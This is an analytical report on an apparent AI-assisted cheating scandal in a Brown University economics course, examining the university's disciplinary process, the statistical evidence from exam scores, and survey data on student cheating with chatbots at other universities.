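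Serrano called the administration's response "meek". Legal Insurrection's *Brown University Prof Alleges Widespread Cheating With Help From AI* quotes him as saying that the incident was terrible but that "in some sense I'm more disappointed by the reaction of the university". On July 12 he criticized Brown's slowness in an op-ed for The Free Press, an online news outlet. Fox News summarized the op-ed the next day. According to Vero Patriot's *Ivy League Professor Slams University Over AI Cheating Scandal Response* (2026), a news item on a radio station's website, he thinks Brown would have done nothing if he had kept quiet.

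Brian Clark, a Brown spokesman, told Whitford that the procedure is the same whether a professor accuses one student or several. He said that "multiple academic leaders" had been in touch with Serrano to explain how the committee could formally judge his allegations, and that Serrano had not yet provided the necessary details.

These accounts conflict less than they seem to, because Clark gave no dates. If Brown's leaders first explained the procedure in late June, Clark's statement is accurate, and so is Serrano's complaint that the committee ignored him for weeks. Jerry Coyne asks why Brown didn't respond to the original complaint if it took the matter seriously, which Clark's statement doesn't explain. One innocent explanation is that the committee was busy, since most reports of cheating come in the spring semester, but telling a professor that he has used the wrong form takes very little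 time.

The administration did help in the middle of the semester, when a dean approved Serrano's switch to an in-person final. That was probably the most useful thing anyone at Brown did about the problem.

### How Brown judges a cheating case

Love Wallace, the associate dean in charge of the process, described how it works to The Brown Daily Herald in 2025. The academic code that Brown University publishes, whose text dates from 2012, supplies most of the remaining detail. A case normally goes like this:

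1. A professor submits an allegation, for which Brown University provides an online form. If the case concerns an exam, the professor must supply copies of it, state the specific grounds for the charge and explain how they discovered the violation.
2. Wallace considers whether the alleged behavior, if it happened, would violate the code. She then tells the student about the allegation and invites them to a meeting. She may withdraw the allegation after hearing the student's side.
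3. A student with no earlier violations can accept responsibility and skip the hearing. The professor then chooses the penalty, which can be anything from a warning to no credit for the course. The student also completes a project reflecting on what they did.
4. Otherwise, the student goes before a panel of three, made up of a dean and two professors from an elected pool of six. The student may dispute the evidence, call witnesses and decline to answer questions, but may not bring a lawyer.
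5. The panel decides by a preponderance of the evidence, which means that it finds a violation if one is more likely than not. It also sets the penalty.
6. The student has five working days to appeal to the Dean of the College, who will normally consider an appeal only if there is new evidence or a serious procedural error.

The mildest penalty is a reprimand, after which the student can repeat the exercise, but for most offenses the student will at least lose credit for it. Heavier penalties are loss of credit for the course, suspension, dismissal and expulsion, and Brown can revoke a degree if it discovers the offense after graduation. Even a reprimand can do lasting harm, because students must report any penalty when they apply to graduate, law or medical school.

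Between 100 and 145 students go through the process each year. Wallace said the number of reported cases had stayed about the same despite the spread of AI.

### Why a whole class doesn't fit

Clark may be right that the procedure is the same for one student or many. That is a problem because a panel has to decide whether a particular student cheated, while Serrano's data showed that something had gone wrong in a class of 86.

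A panel that relied on the class figures alone would get absurd results. If exactly 50 of the 86 students cheated, the low end of Serrano's estimate, the chance that a student picked at random cheated is about 58 percent. That is more likely than not, so the panel could find against every student in the class, including the 36 who were honest. Philosophers of law call this the gatecrasher paradox, after L. Jonathan Cohen's example of a rodeo where only 499 of 1,000 spectators have paid. Few people think the organizers should be able to win a lawsuit against any spectator they choose. Brown avoids this result by requiring specific grounds against each student.

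That requirement makes a mass case very laborious. Fifty complaints from one course would equal between a third and a half of a normal year's cases. If every student insisted on a hearing, professors would have to fill 100 places on the panels, or about 17 hearings each with a pool of six. Many students would probably accept responsibility instead, but Serrano would still have to prepare 50 separate complaints and Wallace would have to offer 50 meetings.

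Serrano had some evidence about individual students. Dozens of exams contained the same roundabout proof that ChatGPT had produced, and he could have attached those exams to complaints, though it is unclear how much such a match proves about any one student. So the committee's request was reasonable, and he could probably have met it for some students.

The essays Serrano assigned later contained 53 admissions of AI use, which could have provided stronger evidence. But he had encouraged those admissions once the midterm no longer counted. Passing the essays to the committee would have exposed the students who told the truth and spared those who kept quiet. Later classes would probably not have trusted such an invitation.

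In the spring of 2023, another Brown economist, Alex Poterack, saw students in his intermediate microeconomics course looking at one another's papers and talking during the final, so he filmed them with his phone. He then emailed the class that anyone who came forward would get no credit for the course, "and that will be the end of it". He would report any other students he had caught to Wallace. Many students confessed, including some he hadn't noticed. Some students on the video didn't confess, and he reported them.

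The offer works because students don't know what the professor knows. Suppose losing credit for the course is a penalty of 10 and losing a formal case is a penalty of 30. A guilty student who cares only about these penalties should confess if they think the chance of losing a formal case is more than one in three, because 1/3 × 30 = 10. The video made that chance look high. Serrano had no video, so his students could reasonably have thought they were less likely to lose.

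Poterack's solution is also hard to reconcile with the code, under which faculty should refer all suspected cases to the dean's office. One purpose of the rule is to identify repeat offenders, and a student who settles privately with one professor can look like a first offender to the next.

### Harvard's 2012 case

Harvard had to judge an even larger group in 2012, after a take-home final in Introduction to Congress, a course with 279 students. Students could use books, notes and the internet, but could not discuss the exam with anyone else. After the professor reported suspicious similarities between some answers, Harvard's disciplinary body, the Administrative Board, reviewed all the exams and investigated about 125 students.

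The board judged each student separately. In February 2013 Michael Smith, then the dean of Harvard's Faculty of Arts and Sciences, announced that somewhat more than half of the cases had required the student to withdraw from the college for a time. About half of the remaining students received disciplinary probation, and the rest no penalty. If the total was 125, at least 63 students had to leave for a time and about 30 received no penalty.

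Harvard's board took a report about some exams and searched the rest itself, without waiting for the professor to build a case against each student. Brown's committee could likewise have treated Serrano's data from May as a reason to ask for all 86 exams, though the code requires the person who makes a charge to document it. Harvard's approach was slow, and students waited months to learn what would happen to them. It was also better suited to students copying from one another, because two matching exams are evidence about those two students. Brown's investigators would have had to compare exams with a chatbot's answers, which can differ each time it is asked the same question.

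The Harvard case also shows that Pascual was wrong to call the Brown affair the biggest known scandal in the Ivy League. Harvard investigated more students than Serrano had in his whole course, and it forced more of them to withdraw than the 50 he says certainly cheated. Gioino's narrower claim, that the Brown affair is "the largest known AI-assisted cheating scandal in the Ivy League", may well be true, since the Harvard case came a decade before ChatGPT. But universities seldom publicize such cases, so there may be larger ones that aren't publicly known.

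### "De-emphasize punishment"

On July 7, nine days after Pascual's article appeared, Brown University published the final report of its Generative AI in Teaching and Learning (GAITL) Committee. The provost, Francis Doyle, had appointed the committee's 13 faculty and staff members in 2025. The last of the report's ten guiding principles is "De-emphasize punishment". The committee advises the university to avoid "highly restrictive and punitive rules" about generative AI.

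Coyne took this as Brown changing its rules to go easier on students after the scandal, but the dates make that unlikely. The committee gave Doyle a full draft in February 2026, before Serrano's students took the midterm. It gathered further comments that spring, so it could still have dropped or reworded the principle once the case was known. The principle also isn't one of the committee's six recommendations, which include publishing baseline rules for AI use and updating the academic codes.

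The committee gives two main reasons for it. The first is that nobody can check with complete accuracy whether a student has used AI. Programs that claim to detect AI-written text both flag honest students' work and miss dishonest students' work, and the committee cites research showing that they are biased against non-native English speakers. They also can't distinguish an essay written entirely by a chatbot from one in which the chatbot only fixed the grammar. Of 13 universities in the committee's comparison, seven discourage or decline to endorse such programs, and none endorses them. Some students reportedly add errors to their own writing to avoid suspicion.

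The second reason is that Brown needs students to talk openly about how they use AI, and they won't if they are afraid. The committee cites a study by Irene Hou and colleagues as evidence that punitive or unclear policies lead to secrecy and shame, while clear and supportive guidance may increase trust. The committee also expects norms to change, so a use of AI that Brown punishes severely today might be ordinary in a few years.

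Brown has been unclear about AI. In an interview that Brown University (2026) published in August, Michael Littman, the associate provost for AI and a co-chair of the committee, said that more than half of the syllabi the committee's team sorted with a language model had nothing on AI. The figures in the report are worse. Three-quarters of courses had no AI policy in 2023–24, and two-thirds had none in 2024–25.

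The committee also asked for feedback from people at Brown, and 105 faculty members replied. More than three-quarters of them said that their courses had an AI policy, far more than the syllabi suggest. The gap may be partly because the feedback came later, in October 2025, when more professors may have adopted one. But professors who already had views on AI were also more likely to reply, and the committee warns against treating the replies as a representative sample. Of those who replied, 75 percent were worried about cheating and 95 percent were worried that students would learn less in the long term.

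Of the 147 undergraduates who replied, 74 percent were also worried about cheating. This helps the committee's case a little, because the university could work with students who dislike cheating. But students who stayed honest while classmates cheated may want more punishment.

### The critics' reply

Coyne calls the committee's advice "softness on cheaters". He suspects that Brown sees students either as victims or as customers whose tuition buys them good grades, but he offers no evidence about the committee's motives. A better objection is that unclear syllabi don't excuse students who took a closed-book exam and signed a pledge.

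Brown's code supports this objection. Students taking an exam must answer from their own memory and ability, with no help except what the instructor specifically authorizes. The code lists unauthorized assistance on a take-home exam as cheating, and misunderstanding the code is no excuse. So a syllabus that doesn't mention AI doesn't permit it on an exam. Littman said in August that it is "really difficult to hold students accountable" when nobody has stated a standard for AI use. That is a fair point about homework and essays, but Brown had a standard for exams long before chatbots existed.

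The committee would probably agree. It writes that Brown must enforce "bright lines around misuse" and proposes judging help from AI by the norms for help from people. A roommate can point out confusing passages in a term paper, for instance, but hiring someone to do part of a take-home exam is "completely unacceptable". By that standard, having ChatGPT do it is also unacceptable, even if it is free. One of Coyne's readers made the same comparison when he asked how having AI do an exam differs from having another person do it.

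The argument from uncertainty is also weaker than it seems. Brown has never needed certainty to punish a student, since its panels only have to find that a violation is more likely than not. If it did, it could hardly punish students for getting help from a friend on a take-home exam either.

But uncertainty is a good reason to keep penalties moderate. Suppose a panel finds against 50 students, and the evidence against each makes guilt 70 percent likely. On average, 15 of them are innocent. If the penalty is to retake the exam, those 15 lose an afternoon and go through some stress. If it is suspension, they lose at least a semester and carry a note on their transcripts. Milder penalties do less harm to innocent students, though they also deter fewer students from cheating unless the chance of getting caught goes up.

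Serrano punished very little. He voided the midterm for everyone, lowered the passing mark on the final and told the class that he wouldn't bring charges merely because a student's two scores were far apart. These measures are close to what the committee recommends, and he could take them without proving that any particular student had cheated. His quarrel with Brown is mostly about its silence and whether students face any consequences once a professor has strong evidence. A university could impose mild penalties and still answer its professors promptly.

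### What Brown has done since

In the August interview, Doyle said that Brown was not changing its core values on academic integrity and that faculty had to rethink how they test students. He cited Littman, who often says that students now have the equivalent of "the answer key in an envelope in their desk". Littman said the code committee was still handling the reports it received. Neither mentioned Serrano's class.

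Over the summer, Doyle set up a second, larger committee. According to Brown University's *Committees and Reports* page, the committee's charge includes writing a range of model AI policies that professors can adopt for the 2026–27 academic year. By late August it had shared sample statements, ranging from a complete ban on AI to courses built around it. Doyle also planned fall discussions on whether Brown should have a default university-wide policy. Professors remain free to set their own rules.

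These policies will help students who don't know what a professor allows, but they would have made little difference in ECON 1170, where the rule was already clear. The committee's proposed changes to the code also mostly address unclear cases, such as whether a sentence is still a student's own after AI has corrected its grammar. None of its six recommendations addresses what the code committee should do when a professor suspects half a class of cheating.

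Svrluga reported in mid-July that the university was looking into what had happened in the course. No finding against any student seems to have become public by early December. That doesn't show that Brown dropped the matter, because the code committee can hold hearings in private and keeps many of its records confidential. Some students may have quietly accepted responsibility. Serrano may also never have filed the individual complaints, in which case the committee may have had no cases to hear.

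## Whether the scores prove cheating with AI

Serrano told Svrluga he thinks it is "basically impossible" to explain the data without "massive cheating". For the class as a whole, he is very probably right. But students could have cheated on the closed-book exam without AI, by keeping the textbook open or phoning a friend. Plagiarism Today's *AI Comes to the Ivy League* (2026) allows for this by describing most of the class as using AI "or something else". The scores alone also can't show which students cheated, which Brown's code committee would need to know.

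### The midterm average

The midterm average was 11 to 16 points above the top of its usual range, depending on which of Serrano's figures for earlier years one uses, even though he had made the exam harder. Part of the rise can be explained without cheating, because students had more time at home. A student who gets stuck on a proof in a classroom usually loses the marks, but at home they can take a break and try again later. Someone who would have finished four of five proofs in class, for a score of 80, might well finish the fifth at home.

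Extra time doesn't explain the lack of low scores so well. Forty students scored 100, and the other 46 averaged about 92. A hard course that had suddenly grown to almost three times its previous maximum size would normally include some students who never learned the definitions, and extra time helps them much less than it helps students who nearly understand a problem.

The average also can't distinguish AI from older ways of cheating. The students whose pandemic exam scores Myers described on Pharyngula didn't have ChatGPT.

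### The roundabout proof

The best evidence of AI use is that many of the students gave the same proof as ChatGPT. The question had a simple direct proof, which reasons forward from the assumptions to the conclusion, but ChatGPT's proof was by contradiction.

Serrano hasn't published the question, but proving a simpler statement, that the square of an odd number is odd, shows the difference. The direct proof takes one line. An odd number has the form 2k + 1, and its square is 4k² + 4k + 1, which is an even number plus 1 and therefore odd.

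Suppose n is odd but n² is even. Then n² − n is an even number minus an odd number, so it is odd. But n² − n equals n(n − 1), the product of two consecutive whole numbers. One of them must be even, so the product is even. No number is both odd and even, so n² can't be even when n is odd.

Both proofs are valid, but few people would think of the longer one when the short one is available. A grader might admire the ingenuity of one student who gave the longer proof, but would suspect a common source if 30 students gave it. If all 30 had given the short proof, it would mean very little, since the course should have taught them to do that.

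Why Evolution Is True quotes Serrano telling Whitford that ChatGPT's answers were "kind of correct, but very off", and that he could tell a human hadn't written the contradiction argument. Gioino put the number of exams containing that argument at "dozens", and nobody has published a more exact count.

The graders seem to have noticed the strange passages before they gave the questions to ChatGPT. That makes the comparison a fair test, because ChatGPT could have produced the simple proof, which would have made the suspicion much weaker. Anyone who knows the subject can also check the result by comparing a student's proof with ChatGPT's.

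Nobody seems to have measured how often honest students would write the unusual proof. Beginners often try contradiction first because it gives them an extra assumption, and a class that had recently seen a similar argument in a lecture might imitate it. Serrano knows what he taught and still found the argument contrived, so the rate was probably low. He could estimate the rate by giving the question to students in a supervised room.

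A student whose paper lacks the unusual proof may still have cheated with AI, by using a different chatbot, asking for a simpler proof or rewriting the answer.

### The identical papers

In April The Brown Daily Herald reported that Serrano had also found signs of students working together. Some students who often study together had "absolutely identical" exams and had lost points on the same questions.

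Shared mistakes are usually better evidence of copying than shared correct answers, because there are many ways to go wrong. But losing points on the same question means little here, because most students lost very few points, and if one question was much harder than the rest, most of the lost points would have been on it. Study partners may also share a misunderstanding. Two students making the same wrong step in the same words would be much harder to explain without cheating. Serrano's phrase "absolutely identical" suggests that he saw something like this, though he hasn't published the papers.

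These friends most likely did the exam together or passed answers around. One of them may have gotten the answers from ChatGPT, but identical papers are better evidence of sharing than of AI, since a chatbot rarely gives two people exactly the same reply. Sharing also makes AI users harder to count, because if five friends hand in one ChatGPT answer, all five have cheated but perhaps only one used ChatGPT.

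### The low final

The final average of 48.6 was about 16 points below the previous lowest in the course's history. This comparison is more useful than the one with the midterm, because students took the earlier finals in a classroom too. It shows that the class knew much less than earlier classes, or at least could show much less in three hours.

The drop from the midterm to the final was also unusually large. In earlier years the midterm average was never above 85 and the final average never below 65, so the class average can't have fallen by more than 20 points between the two. In the spring of 2026 the scores of students who took both exams fell by at least 44 points on average. The usual differences in material can't account for that, though earlier classes didn't have unlimited time on the midterm.

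The final measures what students knew at the end of the course, so it is only indirect evidence about what they did on March 5. A student could have earned a good midterm mark honestly and then stopped working.

### Who left

Of the 27 students who never took the final, 22 (81 percent) had perfect midterm scores, compared with 18 of the 59 who took it (31 percent). If midterm scores had nothing to do with who took the final, about 13 of the 27 would have had perfect scores, and the probability of 22 or more would be about 1 in 90,000.

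Strong students would normally have the least reason to leave. A student who had solved every problem on a harder than usual midterm without help could expect to do well on the final, even if Serrano voided the midterm. A student who had copied every answer would have more reason to leave, because they could expect to do very badly on the final.

Students with perfect scores dropped the course at five times the rate of the others (55 percent compared with 11). Some may have had innocent reasons, such as resenting the accusation, dreading an exam in a classroom after signing up for take-home exams, or wanting to protect their grade average once the final became risky. But to explain the gap, these reasons would have to be far more common among students with perfect scores, which is hard to believe because the others averaged about 92 and had almost as much to lose.

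The nine students who stayed enrolled but skipped the final are even harder to explain. Since only 18 students dropped the course, at least four of the nine must have had perfect midterm scores. One or two may have been ill, but it is otherwise strange for someone who knows the material to miss an exam worth at least half the grade.

### Other explanations

An innocent explanation has to account for both a very high midterm and a very low final, ideally along with the odd proof.

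| Explanation | High midterm | Final lower than in earlier years | Same proof as ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unlimited time on the midterm, three hours on the final | Partly | No, earlier finals also had time limits | No |
| Harder material on the final | No | Possibly | No |
| A weaker class, drawn by the take-home format | No | Yes | No |
| Anxiety in the classroom after the shooting | Slightly, if home was calmer | Partly | No |
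| Notes or help from classmates, without AI | Yes | Yes, if students learned less | No |
| AI | Yes | Yes, if students learned less | Yes |

The possibility that the class was weaker deserves the most attention because it could explain the low average on the final without any cheating. Suppose 25 of the 59 students were like those in earlier years and averaged 70 on the final. The other 34 must then have averaged about 33 for the class average to be 48.6. Many students who chose a hard course for its exam format could plausibly score that badly.

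But those students had also taken the midterm. The 59 averaged at least 93 on it, so even if all 25 strong students had scored 100, the other 34 would have averaged about 88, and their average would then have fallen by 55 points on the final. Assuming these students were weaker helps explain their final scores but makes their midterm scores harder to explain.

Unlimited time could explain some of this gap, and anxiety a little more. A student who thinks slowly and panics in classrooms might fall by 40 points without having cheated. But it is very unlikely that one course had dozens of such students, especially since Serrano's earlier classes must also have included slow and nervous people.

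Cheating without AI explains the scores much better than the innocent explanations do. Friends could have pooled their answers, and students who relied on those answers might have learned little before the final. Notes would have helped less, because Serrano had changed the assumptions of the models he taught. Neither pooling answers nor using notes explains why so many students wrote ChatGPT's proof, unless one student got it from ChatGPT and it spread through the class.

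A commenter on Slashdot suggested a clearer test: give students the same exam at home and then again in class. Honest students would have an advantage the second time because they had already solved the questions, so a drop from 100 at home to 20 in class would strongly suggest cheating.

### What the chart shows about individuals

Inside Higher Ed's chart of paired scores makes the evidence look more precise than it is. According to TechSpot's *Professor's chart exposes the scale of AI cheating in college exams*, most students' scores fell by more than 30 points, and probably only the two who scored within 10 percent of their midterm mark took the exams without AI.

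That is far too strict. An honest student's score could drop from 90 with unlimited time to 70 in three hours, a fall of 22 percent, which isn't surprising for a hard exam. Serrano saw a strong group on the final, and it surely included more than one person.

The two matching pairs also don't prove innocence. A student who knew the material well could have used ChatGPT on the midterm to save time and then done well on the final without it. Student 22's midterm score of 55, the lowest in the class, is more convincing evidence of innocence.

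Coyne thought the chart showed no correlation between the two exams, and a reader of his website, Why Evolution Is True, checked and agreed. Correlation runs from −1 to 1, and 0 means a student's score on one exam doesn't help predict their score on the other. The reader left out the perfect midterms and two low scores and got 0.38, so midterm scores account for about 14 percent of the variation in final scores (0.38² ≈ 0.14).

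That correlation is low for two exams in the same course. But nearly everyone scored close to 100 on the midterm, and scores that hardly differ can't predict much. An exam that was far too easy would produce a similar pattern even if nobody cheated. The weak correlation therefore shows that the midterm was useless for ranking students, which was a good reason to void it, but it adds little to the evidence of cheating.

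The Korea Daily reported in November that Serrano now advises professors to treat a gap of 20 points or more between exams as a warning sign. Such a gap is a sensible reason to look at a student's paper or talk to them, but it would be unfair to treat it as proof, particularly when only one of the exams had a time limit.

### From the class to one student

The odd proof can be much stronger evidence about a particular student than their scores, but its strength depends on how often honest students write it. Suppose that 60 of 100 students used AI and that 80 percent of them handed in the odd proof, which makes 48 papers. If 5 percent of the 40 honest students also wrote it, that adds 2 more. Of the 50 students who handed in the odd proof, 48 used AI, so the probability that any one of them did is 96 percent.

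If 20 percent of honest students wrote it, there would be 8 such papers instead of 2, and the probability would fall to 48 out of 56, or about 86 percent. That is still well above the "more likely than not" standard that the code committee requires, but a university that punished all 56 students would punish 8 honest ones.

The starting figure of 60 percent matters too. The table keeps the assumption that 80 percent of AI users wrote the odd proof.

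| Share of the class that used AI | Probability of AI use if 5% of honest students wrote the odd proof | Probability if 20% did |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 96% | 86% |
| 30% | 87% | 63% |
| 10% | 64% | 31% |

In a class where few people cheat, the same proof is therefore much weaker evidence. In Serrano's class, the departures and the collapse on the final are good reasons to start from a high estimate of how many students cheated. But a panel couldn't base that estimate on the number of odd proofs and then use the same proofs against each student, because that would count the evidence twice.

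In the 60 percent example, if 5 percent of honest students wrote the odd proof, a student who didn't write it still has a 24 percent chance of having used AI. Such a student is probably honest, but Serrano couldn't be sure.

A very low score on the final would make it more likely that a student with the odd proof had cheated. But the score is weaker evidence than it seems, because a weak but honest student is more likely both to write a clumsy proof and to do badly on the final.

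### "At least 50"

Pascual doesn't explain where the figure of at least 50 cheaters comes from, though The Next Web calls it Serrano's own count. Only 40 students had perfect midterms, so if the figure is right, at least ten of the other 46 must have cheated too.

One can get to about 50 from the published scores. Twenty-two students with perfect midterms left, and at least 30 others saw their scores fall by more than 30 points, for a total of at least 52. Serrano may have counted differently, and this method would include any honest student who left out of anxiety or did badly under time pressure. Counting only the students who left gives a much lower number. If students with perfect midterms had left at the same rate as everyone else, about four would have gone, so the suspicious excess is about 18.

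The best support for the figure is the 53 admissions that The Korea Daily reported. An admission doesn't depend on guesses about time limits or writing style, and some guilty students probably kept quiet. But the article says only that the students admitted to "using AI tools", which could include using them for homework. No other outlet seems to have reported the number.

The newspaper's 62 percent is 53 of the original 86 students, but 18 of the 86 had dropped the course and may never have written the essay. If they didn't, 53 of at most 68 students admitted using AI, or at least 78 percent. At least 13 of the 18 who dropped the course had perfect midterms, and many of them probably cheated too. If the admissions were about the midterm, the figure of 50 is probably too low. Without the admissions, the published evidence supports the vaguer word Whitford used in July, "dozens".

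## How common AI cheating is beyond this class

Commentators soon treated Serrano's class as a sign of what was happening everywhere. Gioino wrote that Brown was "far from alone." She reported that 57 percent of American college students use AI in their coursework every week, and that "just last week" 47 percent of surveyed Harvard seniors had admitted to cheating. But the 57 percent includes students who use AI with their professors' permission, and the Harvard figure is two years old and covers all cheating, with or without AI.

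### Using AI and cheating with it

The 57 percent comes from Gallup's *AI Is Routine for College Students, Despite Campus Limits*. Gallup surveyed 3,801 students in October 2025, recruiting them from an online panel that people volunteer to join. About one in five used AI daily. Students most often used it for help with coursework they didn't understand and to check their answers, which many courses allow. But 53 percent said their school discouraged or prohibited AI, so some of this use probably broke the rules.

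The measured rate of AI use depends heavily on what students are asked. *Student Generative AI Survey 2026* (Stephenson and Armstrong, 2026) reports on a British poll of 1,054 full-time undergraduates, taken in December 2025. It found that 94 percent had used generative AI to help with assessed work, but only 12 percent had put AI-generated text directly into that work, up from 3 percent two years earlier. Sixty-one percent had used AI to explain a concept.

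Even the 12 percent isn't a cheating rate. Some courses now encourage or require AI use, so some of those students were following instructions. The figure might also leave out students who had a chatbot solve a problem and then wrote out the solution in their own words.

### The Harvard figure

The 47 percent comes from *The Graduating Class of 2024* (Zhao and Kim, 2024), part of an annual survey of Harvard's graduating class by The Crimson, the student newspaper. Gioino probably took it from an essay that Fortune had published six days earlier, which correctly dated the survey to 2024 and gave the number of respondents as 850. By then The Crimson had newer results, and *The Graduating Class of 2026* (Lemann and Ory, 2026) reports that 25 percent of this year's seniors had cheated.

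| Harvard class | Said they had cheated in any way | Said they had used AI improperly |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 25.5% | no figure |
| 2024 | 47% | just over 30% |
| 2025 | 30% | 30% |
| 2026 | 25% | 33% |

The AI column combines answers to slightly different questions. Seniors in the Class of 2024 were asked about submitting AI-generated work for assignments that didn't call for it. The next year's seniors were asked about turning in such work as their own (Hill and Peña, 2025, *The Graduating Class of 2025*), and this year's were asked about using AI against an instructor's rules.

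Admitted cheating nearly halved between 2024 and 2026 while improper AI use hardly changed, so AI is unlikely to explain the 2024 peak. Many in the Class of 2024 spent their first year studying remotely during the pandemic, which may partly explain it.

In the 2026 figures, more students had used AI against the rules than said they had cheated. At least 8 percent of respondents, about a quarter of those who broke the AI rule, must have done so without admitting to cheating. Some students evidently don't think of it as cheating. The Daily Princetonian (2026) found the same pattern at Princeton. There, 24.8 percent of seniors admitted to violating the Honor Code on an assignment or exam, but 27 percent of seniors studying for a Bachelor of Arts and 46 percent of those in engineering had used a chatbot when it was banned.

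These numbers are high, but they cover four years of college, and much of the cheating was on homework. At Harvard, 64 percent of the 2026 seniors who admitted cheating had done so on a take-home assignment, essay or project. That group is 16 percent of all respondents and includes people who did it once.

Many students also didn't answer. *The Graduating Class of 2026* (Robinson, Kettles and colleagues, 2026) reports that 680 of 1,714 Harvard seniors responded, or 40 percent. At Princeton, 476 of 1,491 seniors did. If half of the Harvard seniors who ignored the survey had cheated, compared with a quarter of those who answered it, the true share of cheaters at Harvard would be about 40 percent.

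Official records are much less useful. Of the Harvard seniors who had used AI illicitly, 93 percent said nobody had discovered it, and only 2.6 percent had been disciplined. Princeton's disciplinary committee received 42 reports of academic infractions in 2023–24, ten of which involved AI on take-home work, according to *What's Foul and Fair When Students Use AI?* (Cipriano, 2025). If even 27 percent of Princeton's 2026 seniors used AI when it was banned, that is about 400 people.

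Many students admitted to cheating before chatbots existed. The Daily Princetonian found that 36 percent of the Class of 2022, who graduated months before ChatGPT came out, had violated the Honor Code. At Brown, The Brown Daily Herald (2012) found that almost 40 percent of students had been dishonest in some way, though only 6.4 percent had used forbidden notes on a take-home test or assignment. Its poll a year earlier had put overall dishonesty at about 20 percent. Students' behavior probably didn't change that much in a year, so small differences between such polls don't mean much.

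AI therefore hasn't clearly increased the share of students who admit to cheating. But these surveys count a student who copied one answer as a freshman the same as one who had a chatbot do every assignment, so the amount of cheating could have risen a lot without changing the share of students who have ever cheated.

### The largest study

The largest study of undergraduates' AI use so far appeared in Science in May 2026. Berkeley researcher Igor Chirikov and colleagues at Cornell University and the University of Technology Sydney surveyed more than 95,000 students at 20 public research universities in the spring of 2024. Chirikov told Kapoor, in an interview for Berkeley's news service, that at least 9 percent of the students who used AI had cheated with it. Since about two-thirds of students used AI, that is roughly 6 percent of everyone surveyed.

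People tend to under-report their own misconduct, so the researchers asked about it indirectly. One common indirect method is a list experiment, which estimates how many students have cheated without any of them having to admit it. Half the respondents see a list of, say, four harmless activities and report only how many they have done. The other half see the same list with cheating added. If the first group averages 2.00 and the second 2.09, about 9 percent have cheated.

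This makes it easier for students to be honest, but those who don't realize they broke a rule still won't report it, so Chirikov calls the figures conservative. He also says the survey already feels as if it came "from a past life", because AI has become more capable since 2024 and students use it more.

At Harvard, by contrast, more than 30 percent of seniors said that same spring that they had submitted AI-generated work for assignments that didn't call for it. The universities are different, but the question wording probably matters too, since a student could say yes to The Crimson's question without thinking of themselves as a cheater.

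Chirikov and his colleagues also found that 26 percent of daily AI users had cheated with it, compared with 7 percent of monthly users. If half of all students became daily users and that rate held, the cheaters among them would make up 13 percent of all students. But Chirikov says it isn't clear whether using AI often leads students to cheat, or whether students inclined to cheat use it more. If the second explanation is right, the rate among daily users should fall as students less inclined to cheat start using AI every day.

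Grades provide some evidence that doesn't depend on students' own accounts. Times Higher Education's *Grade inflation much higher in ‘AI-exposed’ degrees* covers Chirikov's other research, on rising grades. AI is a plausible cause, but higher grades aren't necessarily evidence of cheating, because AI help that professors allow can raise grades just as much.

### What students believe about one another

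The most quoted figure about schools comes from *How Teens Use and View AI*, a Pew Research Center report by McClain, Anderson and colleagues (2026). In a fall 2025 survey of 1,458 Americans aged 13 to 17, 59 percent thought that students at their school used chatbots to cheat at least somewhat often. The teenagers were asked what happened "as far as they know" and decided for themselves what counted as cheating. Michael Robb, the head of research at the advocacy group Common Sense Media, said that both teachers and students find that hard to decide (Education Week, 2026).

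The 59 percent is weak evidence of how many teenagers cheat. If 50 students in a school of 1,000 regularly cheated with AI and everyone knew it, all 1,000 could truthfully say that it happens often, even though only 5 percent did it.

Among teenagers who had used chatbots for schoolwork, 76 percent thought cheating happened regularly. About 40 percent of other teenagers thought so, according to a rough calculation from Pew's figures. Chatbot users may know more about what their classmates do, or they may assume that others behave as they do.

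College students also think worse of their classmates than of themselves. In the University of Michigan's *Results of the Fall 2025 U-M Undergraduate Student GenAI Sentiment Survey*, 78 percent of students said they always or usually followed the rules on AI, but 80 percent thought their peers did so only sometimes, rarely or never. The 1,611 respondents weren't a representative sample, since they came from classes whose instructors volunteered to share the survey, but this is unlikely to explain such a large gap.

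To some extent, students are probably both hiding their own misconduct and overestimating other people's, as studies have found they do with drinking. Harvard's Class of 2024 guessed that 55 percent of their classmates had cheated, not far above the 47 percent who admitted it.

Overestimates of cheating could encourage more of it. Students who feel less guilty about cheating when everyone else seems to be doing it are more likely to cheat after reading that 57 percent of students do. That figure is actually the share of students who use AI.

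### Accounts from Stanford, Princeton and Penn

Theo Baker's New York Times essay, which Serrano cited, is the best-known student account. Baker started at Stanford about two months before ChatGPT came out. The Decoder's *A Stanford student reflects on his ChatGPT class* summarizes his argument that AI turned an existing culture of dishonesty into the default. He describes classmates who had ChatGPT open in the next browser tab as they signed pledges that they hadn't used it. He also cites a campus survey in which 49 percent of 849 computer science majors said they would rather cheat on an exam than fail.

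The story about the pledges is good evidence that some students break pledges they have signed, as many of Serrano's seem to have done. The survey result is weaker evidence because it concerns a hypothetical choice that most Stanford students will never face. Baker also describes students embezzling dorm funds and faking Covid infections to get food delivery credits, but a writer who sets out to describe a culture of fraud will naturally pick the worst examples.

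Pranjal Modi, a Princeton student, described an exam more like Serrano's midterm. He told Cipriano that the first exam in one of his advanced engineering classes was take-home, and that it was "kind of crazy for the average to be that high" in such a difficult course. He strongly suspected that many of his classmates had used AI. Another student, Evelyn Wellmon, said she knew "so many people" who used it to turn in problem sets, though neither she nor Modi could know how many people had cheated.

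Sangitha Aiyer, a student at the University of Pennsylvania, thinks professors greatly exaggerate the problem. In a column for the student newspaper, she writes that after almost every written assignment one semester, her professor berated the class for using AI. She says her classmates looked as confused as she was, and she believes most had done nothing wrong. She calls the result "a sort of a witch hunt" and says it damages trust between professors and students.

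Confused faces don't prove much, since a guilty student could easily look confused too. Some of Aiyer's reasons for doubting that cheating is widespread are also weak. She says AI-generated code is usually inefficient or doesn't run, but Svrluga notes that chatbots can now write compelling essays and solve difficult math problems. Aiyer also writes that computer science students often get caught, which may be true at Penn but is very different from what Harvard seniors report.

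Her claim about the harm is better supported. If a quarter of a class cheated and the professor lectures everyone, the other three quarters hear an accusation they don't deserve. In the British survey, fear of being accused of cheating was among the most common reasons students gave for avoiding AI, even though many uses are allowed.

### How typical ECON 1170 was

Serrano says at least 50 of his 86 students (58 percent) cheated on a single exam. Only 16 percent of Harvard's 2026 seniors admitted to cheating on any take-home assignment, essay or project in four years. Some cheaters surely don't admit it in surveys, but most would have to hide it for Serrano's class to be typical.

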